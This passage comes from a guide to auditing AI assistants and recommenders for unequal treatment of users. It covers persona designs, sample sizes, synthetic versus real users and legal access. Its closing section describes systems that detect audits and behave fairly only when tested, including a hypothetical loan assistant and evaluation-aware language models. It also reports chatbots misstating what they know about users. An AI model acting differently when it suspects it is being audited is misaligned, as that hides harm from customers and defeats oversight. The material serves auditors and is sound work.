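The sample sizes in the previous section are for a single comparison, such as customers aged 33 against customers aged 60. Customers also differ in income, housing, family, health and much else, and the assistant might respond to any of these or only to a combination of them. An auditor can test only a few of the possible personas and can choose them in several ways.

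### How many personas there are

Suppose the auditor of the loan assistant lists ten yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the customer is over 50, rents, or has borrowed before. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible personas. Each has ten neighbours that differ from it in one attribute, so the number of matched pairs is

1,024 × 10 / 2 = 5,120

Detecting a five-point gap took 469 questions per pair in the earlier example. Asking every persona 469 questions would require about 480,000 answers, which is expensive but possible for a chatbot. It is not feasible for a recommender, because each persona needs several accounts running for days.

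Most attributes have more than two values. With four values each, ten attributes give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 personas and about 15.7 million matched pairs. The auditor also has to choose which values to test, and *GenFair* (2025) borrows two rules for this from software testing. The first is to divide an attribute into ranges that the system probably treats alike and test one value from each. The second is to add values near the limits, such as ages 18 and 65. For the loan assistant, the bank's own thresholds, such as a minimum income, would be natural limits to test. Abeliuk and colleagues warn against extreme or implausible values, because they may reveal some bias but misrepresent how it works in ordinary use.

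Including conversation and viewing history makes the number of possible user profiles unlimited. In the audit of X, an account could respond to each post in four ways, so 20 posts allow 4²⁰ sequences of responses, more than a trillion. The posts an account sees also depend on its earlier responses.

### One attribute at a time from a single baseline

The simplest design takes one baseline persona and changes each attribute in turn. Ten yes-or-no attributes need only 11 personas, and any difference between the baseline and a variant is easy to interpret. The X researchers used this design with 14 baselines. They found signs that the same change had opposite effects on different personas, so a single baseline could have been misleading.

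The design also never changes two attributes together. Suppose the baseline customer is a 33-year-old homeowner, and the assistant omits the total cost only for renters over 50. Changing only the customer's age or only their housing status has no effect, so the audit misses the omission.

*HINTER* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 language models, including the long-superseded GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, for cases in which changing two attributes together alters the output but changing either one alone does not. In one test, GPT-3.5 classified a film review as negative. It still did so when the researchers changed "British moviegoers" to "Pakistani moviegoers" or changed "people" elsewhere in the text to "trans women", but with both changes it classified the review as positive. Changing one attribute at a time would have missed 16.62% of the cases in which changing two altered a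 model's output. The method counts any changed output as bias, so some cases could be noise if a model varies its answers to the same text.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, added attributes to existing fairness tests, for example changing "female employee" to "older female employee". They tested ten models on 479,066 altered items. In tasks with a right answer, the extra attribute caused some new errors and removed some old ones, even when overall accuracy hardly changed. Some answers would also change if the same questions were asked twice, so the auditor should compare the counts of new and removed errors with those from a same-persona control.

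Both studies varied the attributes of people described in a text, not those of the user. They are good evidence that models respond to combinations of attributes, but they can't show how often a chatbot treats its own users this way.

### Factorial designs and aliasing

A full factorial design tests every combination of the chosen attributes, so three yes-or-no attributes require eight personas. The auditor can estimate the effect of each attribute and its interactions, meaning how that effect changes with the value of another attribute.

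Reporting only the average effect of each attribute would discard much of this information. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a system that accepts only Black men and white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, the system accepts half of each race and half of each gender. Both averages look fair, yet it rejects every Black woman and every white man. Changing one attribute at a time would reveal this, because changing either race or gender reverses the decision, whichever persona the test starts from.

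A full design soon becomes too large, so auditors may prefer a fractional factorial design, which tests a carefully chosen part of the combinations. But this design can't separate certain effects from one another, a problem called aliasing. The following half of a three-attribute design shows the problem.

| Age | Housing | Work | Risks mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | Rents | Self-employed | 4 |
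| 60 | Rents | Employed | 2 |
| 33 | Owns | Employed | 2 |
| 60 | Owns | Self-employed | 4 |

The assistant mentions four risks to self-employed customers and two to employed customers, while the averages do not differ by age or housing. It may be responding to the customer's work, or it may ignore work and mention four risks to young renters and older homeowners, and two to everyone else. These four rows fit both explanations because the self-employed customers are all young renters or older homeowners, and the employed customers are neither.

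NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, explains that the estimate for each of the three attributes is the sum of its own effect and the interaction of the other two. The design therefore relies on interactions being small, which is awkward for an auditor who suspects that the assistant targets a combination of attributes.

Testing the other four personas removes the aliasing, as *Generators and defining relationships* explains, so an auditor can start with half the design and complete it only if a result looks surprising. Aliasing is less severe in larger fractions. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) describes an eight-run experiment with four factors in which no factor's effect is aliased with a two-way interaction, though the two-way interactions are still aliased with each other in pairs. With ten attributes, 32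 personas can separate the individual effects from two-way interactions, but separating those interactions from each other takes 128.

### Covering arrays

A covering array is a set of tests that contains every combination of values for any two inputs, or for any larger number the tester chooses. Software testers use these arrays to find faults that only certain combinations trigger. In a persona audit, each column of the array is an attribute and each row is a persona. *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (Choi, Kim and Oh, 2011) describes a standard construction in which six personas would cover every pair of values for ten yes-or-no attributes. Five personas can cover at most four such attributes.

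| Persona | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of values (00, 01, 10 and 11). Changing one attribute at a time from a baseline takes 11 personas and covers only three of the four, because it never changes both attributes together. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes how to calculate the share of combinations that any set of tests covers, which is useful for checking personas chosen in some other way.

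The case for covering arrays is that few software faults involve many inputs. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, report that 67% of failures in a NASA database were each triggered by a single input value. Combinations of up to two values accounted for 93%, and up to three for 98%. No failure in the systems they reviewed needed more than six values. They caution that testing only pairs may miss 10–40% of faults or more. Covering all three-way combinations of ten yes-or-no inputs takes only 13 tests. It isn't clear that failures in a language model, which learns its behaviour from data, follow the same pattern as faults in hand-written code.

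Covering arrays must be adapted for an audit. A software tester usually knows what each output should be, so one test can reveal a fault, but unequal treatment shows up only in a comparison. Any two of the six personas above differ in six attributes, so none form a matched pair. The auditor can create matched pairs by changing each attribute in turn on each of the six personas. This gives 66 personas and 60 pairs, which test every single-attribute change against every combination of values of any two other attributes. These pairs would include the 60-year-old renters in the earlier example, but they could still miss a rule that depends on four attributes.

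The other change is to repeat the tests. NIST (2016) notes that a covering array guarantees only that each combination appears at least once, which is enough if the same input always produces the same failure. A chatbot's answers vary, so each pair needs many questions. With 469 questions for each of the 66 personas, the auditor needs about 31,000 answers, and more after correcting for 60 comparisons.

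### Personas drawn from a population

None of these designs accounts for how common each persona is. Some personas may be impossible, such as a retired 18-year-old, and the auditor has to remove them. Drawing personas from population data mostly avoids this if the auditor preserves the relationships between attributes. For the X audit, the researchers chose each persona's education based on age, gender and race, and its political group based on age and gender.

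A random sample of personas is a good way to estimate what typical users experience, but it tends to omit small groups. In a random draw of 14 personas, a group that makes up 2% of the population has only about a 25% chance of appearing. The auditor can include more personas from small groups, then give them less weight when calculating the average for all users.

### What random pairs can guarantee

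The rule of three from the previous section also applies to randomly chosen pairs of personas. Suppose the assistant treats the two customers differently in 1% of all matched pairs, and the auditor recognises every such case when testing it. By testing 299 random pairs, the auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one such case, however many pairs exist in total.

The guarantee depends on the 1% figure, and a policy aimed at a rare combination of attributes may affect far fewer pairs. Suppose the assistant omits the risks only for customers with particular values of some of the ten attributes. A matched pair reveals this only if exactly one of its two customers is in the targeted group.

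| Attributes the policy depends on | Pairs that would reveal it | Chance that 299 random pairs include one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 7.5% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 3.1% | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 1.1% | 96% |
| 8 | 0.6% | 85% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 44% |

If an auditor finds no unequal treatment in 299 random pairs, that is good evidence against a fairly broad policy but almost none against one aimed at a single persona. If each attribute has four levels, the chance of finding a single-persona policy with 299 pairs falls to about 1 in 1,750, and a 95% chance would require about 1.6 million pairs.

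The figure of 299 pairs also assumes that the auditor recognises every case, which is optimistic. If each test has 80% power, the auditor needs 373 pairs. With a 5% false-positive rate, 299 tests would produce about 15 false alarms alongside two or three real cases, so the auditor has to check the flagged pairs again.

### Following up suspicious results

Adaptive search builds this second check into the plan. The auditor tests many pairs cheaply, then concentrates on the parts of the space where differences appear. For the loan assistant, this could work as follows:

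1. Test 300 random pairs with 20 questions each.
2. Take the 15 pairs with the largest gaps and test their neighbours, to learn which attributes the gaps depend on.
3. Write down one or two specific claims, such as "the assistant mentions the total cost less often to renters over 50".
4. Test those claims with new questions and no data from the earlier steps.

Retesting on fresh data is essential because the search picks out chance differences as well as real ones. Among 300 pairs with no real difference, the largest gap will typically be about three standard errors from zero, which would look highly significant to someone who saw only that pair. Fresh data removes this selection bias, and the auditor then needs to correct only for the one or two claims tested.

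Adaptive search can greatly reduce the number of tests needed when a policy affects many similar personas. If the assistant tells older renters somewhat less than other users and older self-employed renters much less, finding the first difference helps the auditor find the second. When a policy affects exactly one persona, results from other personas don't help locate it, so adaptive search is no better than random sampling.

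### The difficulty of checking every subgroup

Instead of choosing pairs, an auditor could collect answers given to many customers and ask a computer to find any subgroup that the assistant treats differently. Kearns and colleagues studied how hard this is. They measure the unfairness to a group as

share of the population in the group × gap between the group's rate and the overall rate

The audit must find a group whose score exceeds a chosen limit, or report that no such group exists.

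They proved that this is computationally equivalent to a form of agnostic learning, which means finding the most accurate available rule for predicting labels, even if none is perfect. Suppose the assistant mentions the total cost to half of all customers, but to only 20% of older renters, who make up a fifth of customers. The rate among everyone else is then 57.5%. Guessing "not told" for older renters and "told" for the rest is right for 62% of customers (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 57.5%), while a guess that ignores the group is right for 50%. A mistreated group therefore provides a rule for predicting who was told. Conversely, any rule that predicts better than guessing identifies a group that the assistant treats differently.

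Computer scientists already had strong evidence that agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, so auditing is too. Under standard assumptions, no method can always find a mistreated group in a reasonable time when there are many attributes. This holds even for groups defined by a simple list of conditions, such as "over 50, renting and self-employed". *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) adds that detecting that some group is mistreated, without identifying it, is also hard.

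The result matters less for a small audit. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,049 groups of this kind, since a condition can require a "yes", require a "no" or ignore the attribute, and a laptop can check them all in seconds. Forty attributes define about 12 billion billion groups, too many to check one by one. The obstacle is computing time, since the amount of data needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

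Kearns and colleagues point out that ordinary machine-learning methods often succeed in practice at problems that are intractable in the worst case. They used simple regression to search a dataset about crime in US communities for unfairly treated groups, defined in terms of 18 protected attributes. An auditor can directly verify any group that such a search finds, but a search that finds nothing may have missed one. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* shows that an auditor can give a guarantee if the data pass certain tests of their distribution, though customer records may not pass them.

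Two limits remain even with unlimited computing power. The unfairness score gives little weight to small groups, so a group making up 0.1% of customers can never score above 0.001, however badly the assistant treats it. The auditor must also restrict the search to groups they can describe in advance. Otherwise the search can always define a group as "everyone who wasn't told the total cost", and the assistant will count as unfair to that group.

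### Which attributes to test first

Since no design can test every attribute, the auditor should rank them by how much harm unequal treatment would do, how much unequal treatment would benefit the system, and how easily the system can detect the attribute.

The first consideration is whether an attribute is visible to the system, because one that leaves no trace in the profile, message or history can't affect the answer. A more visible attribute doesn't always have a larger effect, though. According to Abeliuk and colleagues, some auditors prefer implied signals because an explicit mention of race can trigger safeguards that mask a model's usual behaviour.

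An incentive should raise an attribute's priority, but its absence is no reason to drop one. A bank gains nothing by giving worse explanations to people with a particular accent or dialect, yet its assistant could have learned to do so from its training data. A possible ranking for the loan audit is:

| Attribute | Likely harm | Incentive | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent need for money | High: may be unable to repay | Strong: likely to sign quickly | Often stated in the message |
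| First-time borrower | High: least likely to know the risks | Strong: unlikely to notice an omission | Bank's records |
| Age | Medium | Strong, if younger customers sign more when they hear fewer risks | Date of birth |
| First language | Medium: may miss a brief warning | Weak | Writing style |
| Gender | Medium | Weak | Name or title |
| Religion | Medium | Weak | Seldom visible |

These ratings are judgements, and a regulator might move age, gender and religion to the top because the law often protects them.

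The auditor could then test all eight combinations of the top three attributes, using each combination with every row of the six-row covering array that sets the other seven. That makes 48 personas, with 24 matched pairs for each of the top three attributes. Asking each persona 20 questions produces 960 answers, or 480 pairs of answers per top attribute, just over the 469 needed earlier. The real requirement is somewhat higher, because pairs that share a question tend to give similar results. Keeping perhaps a fifth of the budget for random pairs from the whole space would also be sensible, since the ranking includes only what the auditor already suspects.

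## Checking synthetic users against real ones

Those 48 customers are all invented. Critics of audits with synthetic users, including platforms, usually object that a new account with simple habits doesn't receive what real people receive. A real 60-year-old may have banked with the same company for thirty years, and few customers would ask the auditor's exact question.

One of the two claims an audit can support is that the system responds to an attribute. If two customers differ only in age and the assistant consistently tells only the older one about the total cost, then age affects its answers, however unusual the two customers are. HUD's testers in 1977 didn't intend to rent the homes they asked about, but an agent who offered them different homes was still discriminating.

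The other claim is that real users experience a difference of the measured size. The objection applies much more strongly to this claim because it depends on how real customers behave and what information the assistant has about them. The objection also weakens null results. If a platform uses declared age only in combination with a long history, an audit of week-old accounts will miss the effect of age.

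Research on YouTube shows why the two claims need separate evidence. *Auditing the audits* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2024) describes how sock puppets that watched conspiracy videos were recommended more of them. But studies of real people's browsing records found that recommendations were not the main reason people watched extreme videos. Both findings can be right because many puppets, unlike people, follow recommendations blindly.

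### How an account's habits change the result

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti built a simulated version of Twitter to measure the effects of how many accounts a puppet follows and how many tweets it reads per session, which auditors often choose arbitrarily. Volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the tweets they saw, liked and retweeted. The researchers used these records, which covered 16.7 million tweet views, to train models that predict engagement.

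They then simulated timelines for 6,363 real accounts from French political Twitter over 15 days. One timeline ranked tweets by predicted engagement and the other showed the newest first. The table gives the median age of the tweets in each.

| Simulated accounts | Newest first | Ranked by engagement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following 10–100 accounts | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Following realistic numbers | 0.8 hours | 4.5 hours | 3.7 hours |
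| Reading 10 tweets per session | 0.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 4.1 hours |
| Reading 50 tweets per session | 1.1 hours | 4.5 hours | 3.4 hours |

The measured gap shrinks by nearly half when puppets follow too few accounts, but grows when they read too few tweets. An auditor therefore can't assume that unrealistic puppets underestimate the gap. Three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts, but the puppets in one earlier audit followed fewer than 60.

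An audit whose personas don't match the real mix of users could also get the average wrong, even if it measured every persona perfectly. Averaged over all users, the engagement ranking showed far-right members of parliament 70% more often than the newest-first timeline did, and it generally favoured the right over the left. But when Bouchaud and Ramaciotti separated users by their politics, the ranking mostly favoured politicians who shared each user's views.

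The simulated ranking, which is not Twitter's own, includes only tweets from followed accounts and doesn't learn from what users do, so the exact figures may not apply to a live platform. They are still a good reason for auditors to vary these habits and report how much the result changes.

### Why audits of YouTube disagree

Researchers have reported conflicting findings on whether YouTube steers people towards popular, mainstream videos or towards niche and extreme ones. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) argue in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems* that differences in method explain part of the disagreement.

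The researchers trained each puppet on 32 videos, either obscure or popular, then showed it a seed video and followed the recommendations for ten steps. They ran puppets with different settings in parallel and included identical puppets as controls.

The last video watched, the seed, affected the popularity of recommendations more than the 32 training videos before it. Changing the seed from obscure to popular shifted the recommended videos' average popularity by 1.5 or 2.9 million views, depending on the training videos. Changing the training videos shifted it by 0.8 or 1.8 million. Average popularity also fell along the chain of recommendations, from 13.7 million views at the first step to 6.0 million at the tenth. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about popular videos if they started from different seeds or stopped at different steps.

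Other choices, such as having puppets watch 10% of a video instead of all of it or use a browser cookie instead of a registered account, made no significant difference. Chandio and colleagues recommend these as ways to save money, but they tested each with only four puppet runs per setting. The confidence interval for watching half of each video instead of a quarter includes an effect of 1.5 million views, as large as one of the seed effects. These shortcuts look promising, but they may still affect the results.

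The researchers also compare two earlier audits that disagreed about YouTube's political leaning. They suggest that the audits may have disagreed because they used different seeds, account histories and viewing times. Their own experiments support the first two explanations but not viewing time.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Auditors who want longer conversations often have a language model play the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice on retail tasks, such as returning an order through a customer-service assistant. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempted 18 tasks with an assistant based on GPT-4o, an older model. The researchers compared the participants' success with that of simulated customers given the same tasks.

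Across six levels of difficulty, American participants' success rates differed from those of the simulated customers by an average of 15 percentage points. The participants succeeded 31% of the time on tasks that the simulated customers never completed, and 39% of the time on tasks that the simulated customers completed 60% of the time.

Part of the first gap probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. They used the results of five simulated runs, and a task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing all five. A new set of simulated customers would probably also have completed some of the tasks that failed every run. The sorting doesn't explain why people did so much worse on the tasks that succeeded in 60% of simulated runs.

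Differences between groups are more worrying for an audit of unequal treatment. Black Americans who spoke African American English succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 51% for White Americans who spoke standard English. The average gap between people and simulated customers was 20 points for the first group and 12 for the second. A single simulated customer can't reveal such a disparity, and it represents one group better than the other.

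Simulated customers used polite phrases in 39% of their messages and asked questions in 19%, about twice the human rates. Among the failed conversations that Seshadri and colleagues examined, the customer was at fault in 62% of those with human customers and 40% of those with simulated ones. When only the model playing the customer changed, the assistant's success rate ranged from 67% to 76%.

Giving a simulated user a richer background may make it less like a real one. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, collected about 1,000 real conversations with chatbots and had seven simulated users attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told only to act as a human user, and 2,102 when given a persona suited to the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes.

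Simulated users with detailed personas also talked about themselves too much. Liu and colleagues scored how far each simulated user's personal disclosures departed from those of real users, with zero meaning no difference. The detailed persona raised GPT-5.2's score from 58 to 92, and scores also rose for two other models. UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, had the best score, 23, but it had an advantage because some of the test conversations came from the dataset used to train it.

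A model told to play a 60-year-old borrower may mention a pension or grandchildren that the auditor never intended to include. If the assistant then gives more cautious advice, the auditor can't tell whether it is responding to the age or to these details. Fixed messages avoid this problem. An auditor who needs a simulated customer to handle follow-up questions should compare its messages with those of real customers, and repeat the audit with a different model playing the customer.

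### What people's own chatbots tell them

The most direct check is to ask real people what they receive. In April and May 2025, for *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues had 800 Americans paste 13 standard questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts and return the answers. Each chatbot had 400 participants, divided equally between Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The researchers asked everyone to keep personalisation switched on.

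Wang and colleagues also surveyed 1,200 people about whether they wanted personalised answers to 60 questions. Two-thirds wanted them for "What should I make for dinner tonight?" but only 21% did for a question about writing computer code. Black respondents wanted answers tailored to their race for 17% of questions, compared with 11% for White respondents, and worried more about both generic and stereotyped answers. Wang and colleagues call this a double bind because personalisation invites stereotyping, but without it users get answers designed for someone else.

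Seven recommendation questions appeared in both studies, so the researchers could compare what people wanted with what they got. Users wanted cuisine recommendations to be more personalised than they were. ChatGPT recommended Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 people and Ethiopian food to four. It suggested a dating app aimed at queer users to only 14 of 77 queer participants. For the other five topics, such as films, the researchers conclude that chatbots personalised more than people wanted.

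That last conclusion is doubtful. The measure of personalisation was the share of a user's recommendations that fell outside the five most common ones. A chatbot that picked films at random would score highly without personalising anything. Same-persona controls would have shown how much of the variation was due to chance.

The comparisons between groups don't have this problem, because the researchers used permutation tests. Of the 22 planned comparisons, most showed no significant difference for either chatbot. Both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women. Gemini also recommended different credit cards and neighbourhoods to them, and there was preliminary evidence that men's cards had slightly higher fees. With about 200 people in each group, the study could miss moderate differences. For an item recommended to about 10% of users, a simple comparison of two groups this size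 has 80% power only if the gap is at least 8 percentage points.

The results were very different with synthetic users. The researchers asked the models the same questions but added an identity cue, either a name or a sentence used earlier by Kantharuban and colleagues, "Keep in mind that I am Black". With the explicit sentence, GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* to 100% of synthetic Black users and 6% of synthetic White users. In the field study, ChatGPT recommended it to one person out of 400.

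Wang and colleagues rightly conclude that synthetic prompts can greatly exaggerate the group differences that real users would see. ChatGPT may seldom know a user's race, and even if it does, it may not consider race when recommending films. The synthetic test still shows what the model does when it knows a user's race and is told to keep it in mind. The loan audit is less likely to exaggerate differences in this way, because the bank's assistant may well receive every customer's date of birth.

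As in Kantharuban and colleagues' study, the chatbot's statements about itself were unreliable. When users had entered their name in ChatGPT's settings, it denied knowing the name in 39% of cases. When they hadn't, it still claimed to know a name in 24% of cases, and 15 of those 36 names were wrong.

The participants came from an online research panel, were mostly aged 25 to 44, and included only Black and White men and women. The study therefore can't show how chatbots treat older people, the group of most interest in the loan audit.

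### The programming interface and the consumer product

Chatbot audits often use the programming interface (API), while customers use an app or website. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent each question through both routes, within seconds of each other, to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They used nine sets of test questions, including one on social bias, and switched off memory and, where possible, web search.

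On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Repeated answers to the same question also agreed 2.1 percentage points more often. For ChatGPT, the accuracy gap between the two routes was about as large as the gap between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4.

The researchers tried to make the API behave like the product by adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' hidden instructions and by changing the sampling and reasoning settings. These changes didn't reliably close the gap. The researchers couldn't confirm that the API and the product used the same model, so different model versions may explain some of the gap.

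These results don't show that paired audits through the API are wrong. If the product is three points less accurate for everyone, the gap between a 33-year-old and a 60-year-old stays the same. The hidden instructions could still change how the chatbot uses a customer's age, and Wang, Baumann and colleagues did not compare personas. Less consistent answers also add noise, so an audit of the product may need a larger sample.

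A sensible compromise is to run the full audit through the API and repeat its main comparison in the product. The researchers asked at most 150 questions every three hours to stay within the companies' limits. At that rate, collecting the 1,366 answers in the earlier loan example would take a little over a day.

### Combining synthetic users with real data

Data donation is the most direct way to learn what real users see. People can install a browser extension that records their feed, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's volunteers did, or send researchers a copy of their account data. In the European Union, they can request that copy under data protection law.

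Donors may not resemble other users. Of 2,258 installations of the Twitter extension, only 739 belonged to people active on the platform. Payment can help. An earlier version of *Personalization in Practice* (Wang, Beeghly and colleagues) reports that people were twice as likely to share their chatbot's stored notes when offered an extra $0.40. Those notes included health histories, illicit drug use and information about friends and children, who had not agreed to share anything.

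Donated data can't replace paired personas, because real 33-year-olds and 60-year-olds differ in far more than age. But an auditor can use the data to make the personas more realistic. For example, the Twitter volunteers typically read 30 tweets per session, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti published the full distribution so that others could program their puppets to match it.

Donated data can also correct the size of an estimate. Suppose the older loan customer hears about 1.3 more risks when the question is neutral, but only 0.3 more when the customer explicitly asks about risks. If 80% of real customers ask explicitly, the average gap is

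0.2 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.5 risks

This still assumes that the assistant treats real customers like the synthetic ones who ask the same kind of question.

Replaying real histories reduces that problem. The auditor takes a donated history, makes two copies that differ only in the declared age, and gives both to the system. This is fairly easy with a chatbot, because the earlier conversation is text. With a recommender, new accounts must watch the same videos, some of which may have disappeared, and an auditor can't replay ten years of viewing in a week. YouTube's recommendations depend strongly on the latest video, which suggests that replaying only recent history may capture much of the effect, although this needs testing on each platform.

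A platform could do this much better with its own logs. It could take a sample of real users, recalculate each person's feed with a different age, and compare the two feeds without creating any accounts. Platforms already run experiments on a scale outsiders can't match. Twitter's researchers used one with nearly two million users to study how its ranking affected politicians' reach. But outsiders would have to trust the platform to choose the sample and report the results honestly.

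### Legal access to platforms and their data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to obtain data from very large platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). One of them, Article 40(4), lets researchers request internal data to study systemic risks after a national regulator has vetted them. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request, for example to protect trade secrets.

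Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts, and is also open to researchers at non-profit organisations. They can use this data to study what is available, but not who received it, so an audit of unequal treatment usually needs the internal data.

That route became usable only on 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect. Early enforcement concerned access to public data. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome for researchers. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access. Article 40 doesn't cover a bank's assistant, so the loan auditor would need the bank or its regulator to cooperate.

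In 2014, Christian Sandvig and colleagues recommended paid testers because they feared the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2016, Sandvig and other researchers challenged the law in court. Some of them planned to test job websites for discrimination with fictitious accounts, which the sites' terms of service prohibited. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court in Washington, DC, held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Act, so the planned research would not be criminal.

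The court then dismissed the case as moot, without deciding whether the First Amendment protects such research. Other courts don't have to follow its reading of the Act. The Supreme Court also interpreted the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but it did not decide whether limits written only in a contract or policy could make access unauthorised.

*Sandvig v. Barr* also doesn't protect an auditor from a claim for breach of contract. In 2022, a federal court in California found that hiQ Labs, a data company, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles and through its contractors' use of fake accounts. A court might be more lenient with a university auditor than with a commercial business, but an auditor can't count on that. Chandio and colleagues describe their YouTube crawls as "legally permissible", citing a court decision and an article about the computer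 fraud law. Those sources do more to support the view that the crawls weren't a crime than the view that they complied with YouTube's terms.

Chatbot companies impose similar terms. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues point out that OpenAI prohibits users from automatically extracting output, and that such clauses may prevent proper scrutiny. Their participants pasted questions by hand into real accounts, which is slower but involves no fake users.

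### Effects on other people

Even a lawful audit can harm people who never agreed to take part. A sock puppet's likes add to the counts that other users see and may influence what the platform recommends to them. Its follows can mislead creators about the size of their audience, and advertisers may pay for ads that no person saw. These effects are tiny for one account but could matter if hundreds of accounts react to political posts during an election.

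Auditors usually can't ask the platform for consent, because a warning would let it change its behaviour before the test. The same argument has long justified sending paired testers to landlords. It justifies deceiving the organisation under test but is a much weaker excuse for deceiving bystanders.

Chandio and colleagues reduced the burden on others by skipping ads where possible, not interacting with other users, and watching only about 4,500 videos. They also bought their accounts from Google for $8 a month each. An auditor can go further by using actions that leave no public trace, such as watching a video without liking it, if those actions are enough for the platform to learn the persona's interests. It also helps to calculate the sample size in advance, because an audit that is too small still burdens others and may not answer its question.

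In the loan audit, the synthetic customers should stop before they apply. An application could take up bank staff's time and trigger a credit check, and the assistant answers questions about the loan before either happens.

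## Detecting systems that behave differently when audited

A synthetic customer who behaves exactly like a real one can still mislead an auditor if the system detects the test and responds differently. Suppose the bank's assistant tells real 60-year-olds about more of the loan's five risks than it tells real 33-year-olds, but discloses all five to any customer it classifies as a tester. A careful paired audit would find no difference between the age groups, and the bank would pass.

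### Three causes of the same reassuring result

The best-documented precedent comes from car emissions testing. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide were affected. The laboratory measurements were accurate, so repeating them would only have produced more clean results. Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

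A platform can treat test accounts differently from real users without trying to deceive an auditor. Platforms look for automated accounts because spammers and fraudsters use them. If a platform suspects that two accounts are bots, it may show both the same popular videos or ignore their likes. An auditor would then find similar feeds for accounts with declared ages of 33 and 60, even if real users of those ages receive different ones.

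A language model may also detect from the text of a request that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. A model trained to be careful might list every risk whenever a question looks like part of a test, whoever seems to be asking.

The company's intention matters a great deal for deciding who is to blame, but auditors can't infer it from the data. Equal treatment of two synthetic customers can result from software built to recognize tests, a bot filter, a model that detects it is being tested, or an assistant that treats everyone fairly.

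### How recognition shrinks the measured difference

Suppose the assistant mentions the late-payment fee in 20% of its answers to real 60-year-olds and 10% of its answers to real 33-year-olds. It recognises 60% of synthetic customers, whatever their age, and treats those equally by mentioning the fee to 15% of them. If r is the share of synthetic customers that the system recognises, then

measured gap = (1 − r) × true gap = 0.4 × 10 = 4 points

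The required sample depends on the square of the gap, so the auditor needs 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many answers.

| Share recognised | Measured gap | Increase in sample | Answers per persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 points | none | about 200 |
| 30% | 7 points | 2 times | about 400 |
| 60% | 4 points | 6.25 times | about 1,200 |
| 90% | 1 point | 100 times | about 20,000 |
| 100% | 0 | no sample is enough | no sample is enough |

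If a system recognises 60% of an audit's requests and shows no gap between personas in those answers, a 10-point gap shrinks to 4 points. An auditor who planned for 10 points and collected 200 answers per persona has only about a 20% chance of detecting it. A larger sample improves that chance, but the auditor will still measure a 4-point gap when real customers experience 10. Sending more requests may also make the audit easier to recognise. If the recognition rate rises to 80%, the measured gap falls to 2 points, and the auditor needs 25 times the original sample to detect it as reliably as planned.

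The auditor rarely knows r, but can calculate how high it would have to be to hide a serious problem. Suppose the confidence interval for the gap runs from −2 to 2 points. A true gap of 10 points would fit that result only if the system recognised at least 80% of the synthetic customers. Reporting this figure lets readers judge whether it is plausible.

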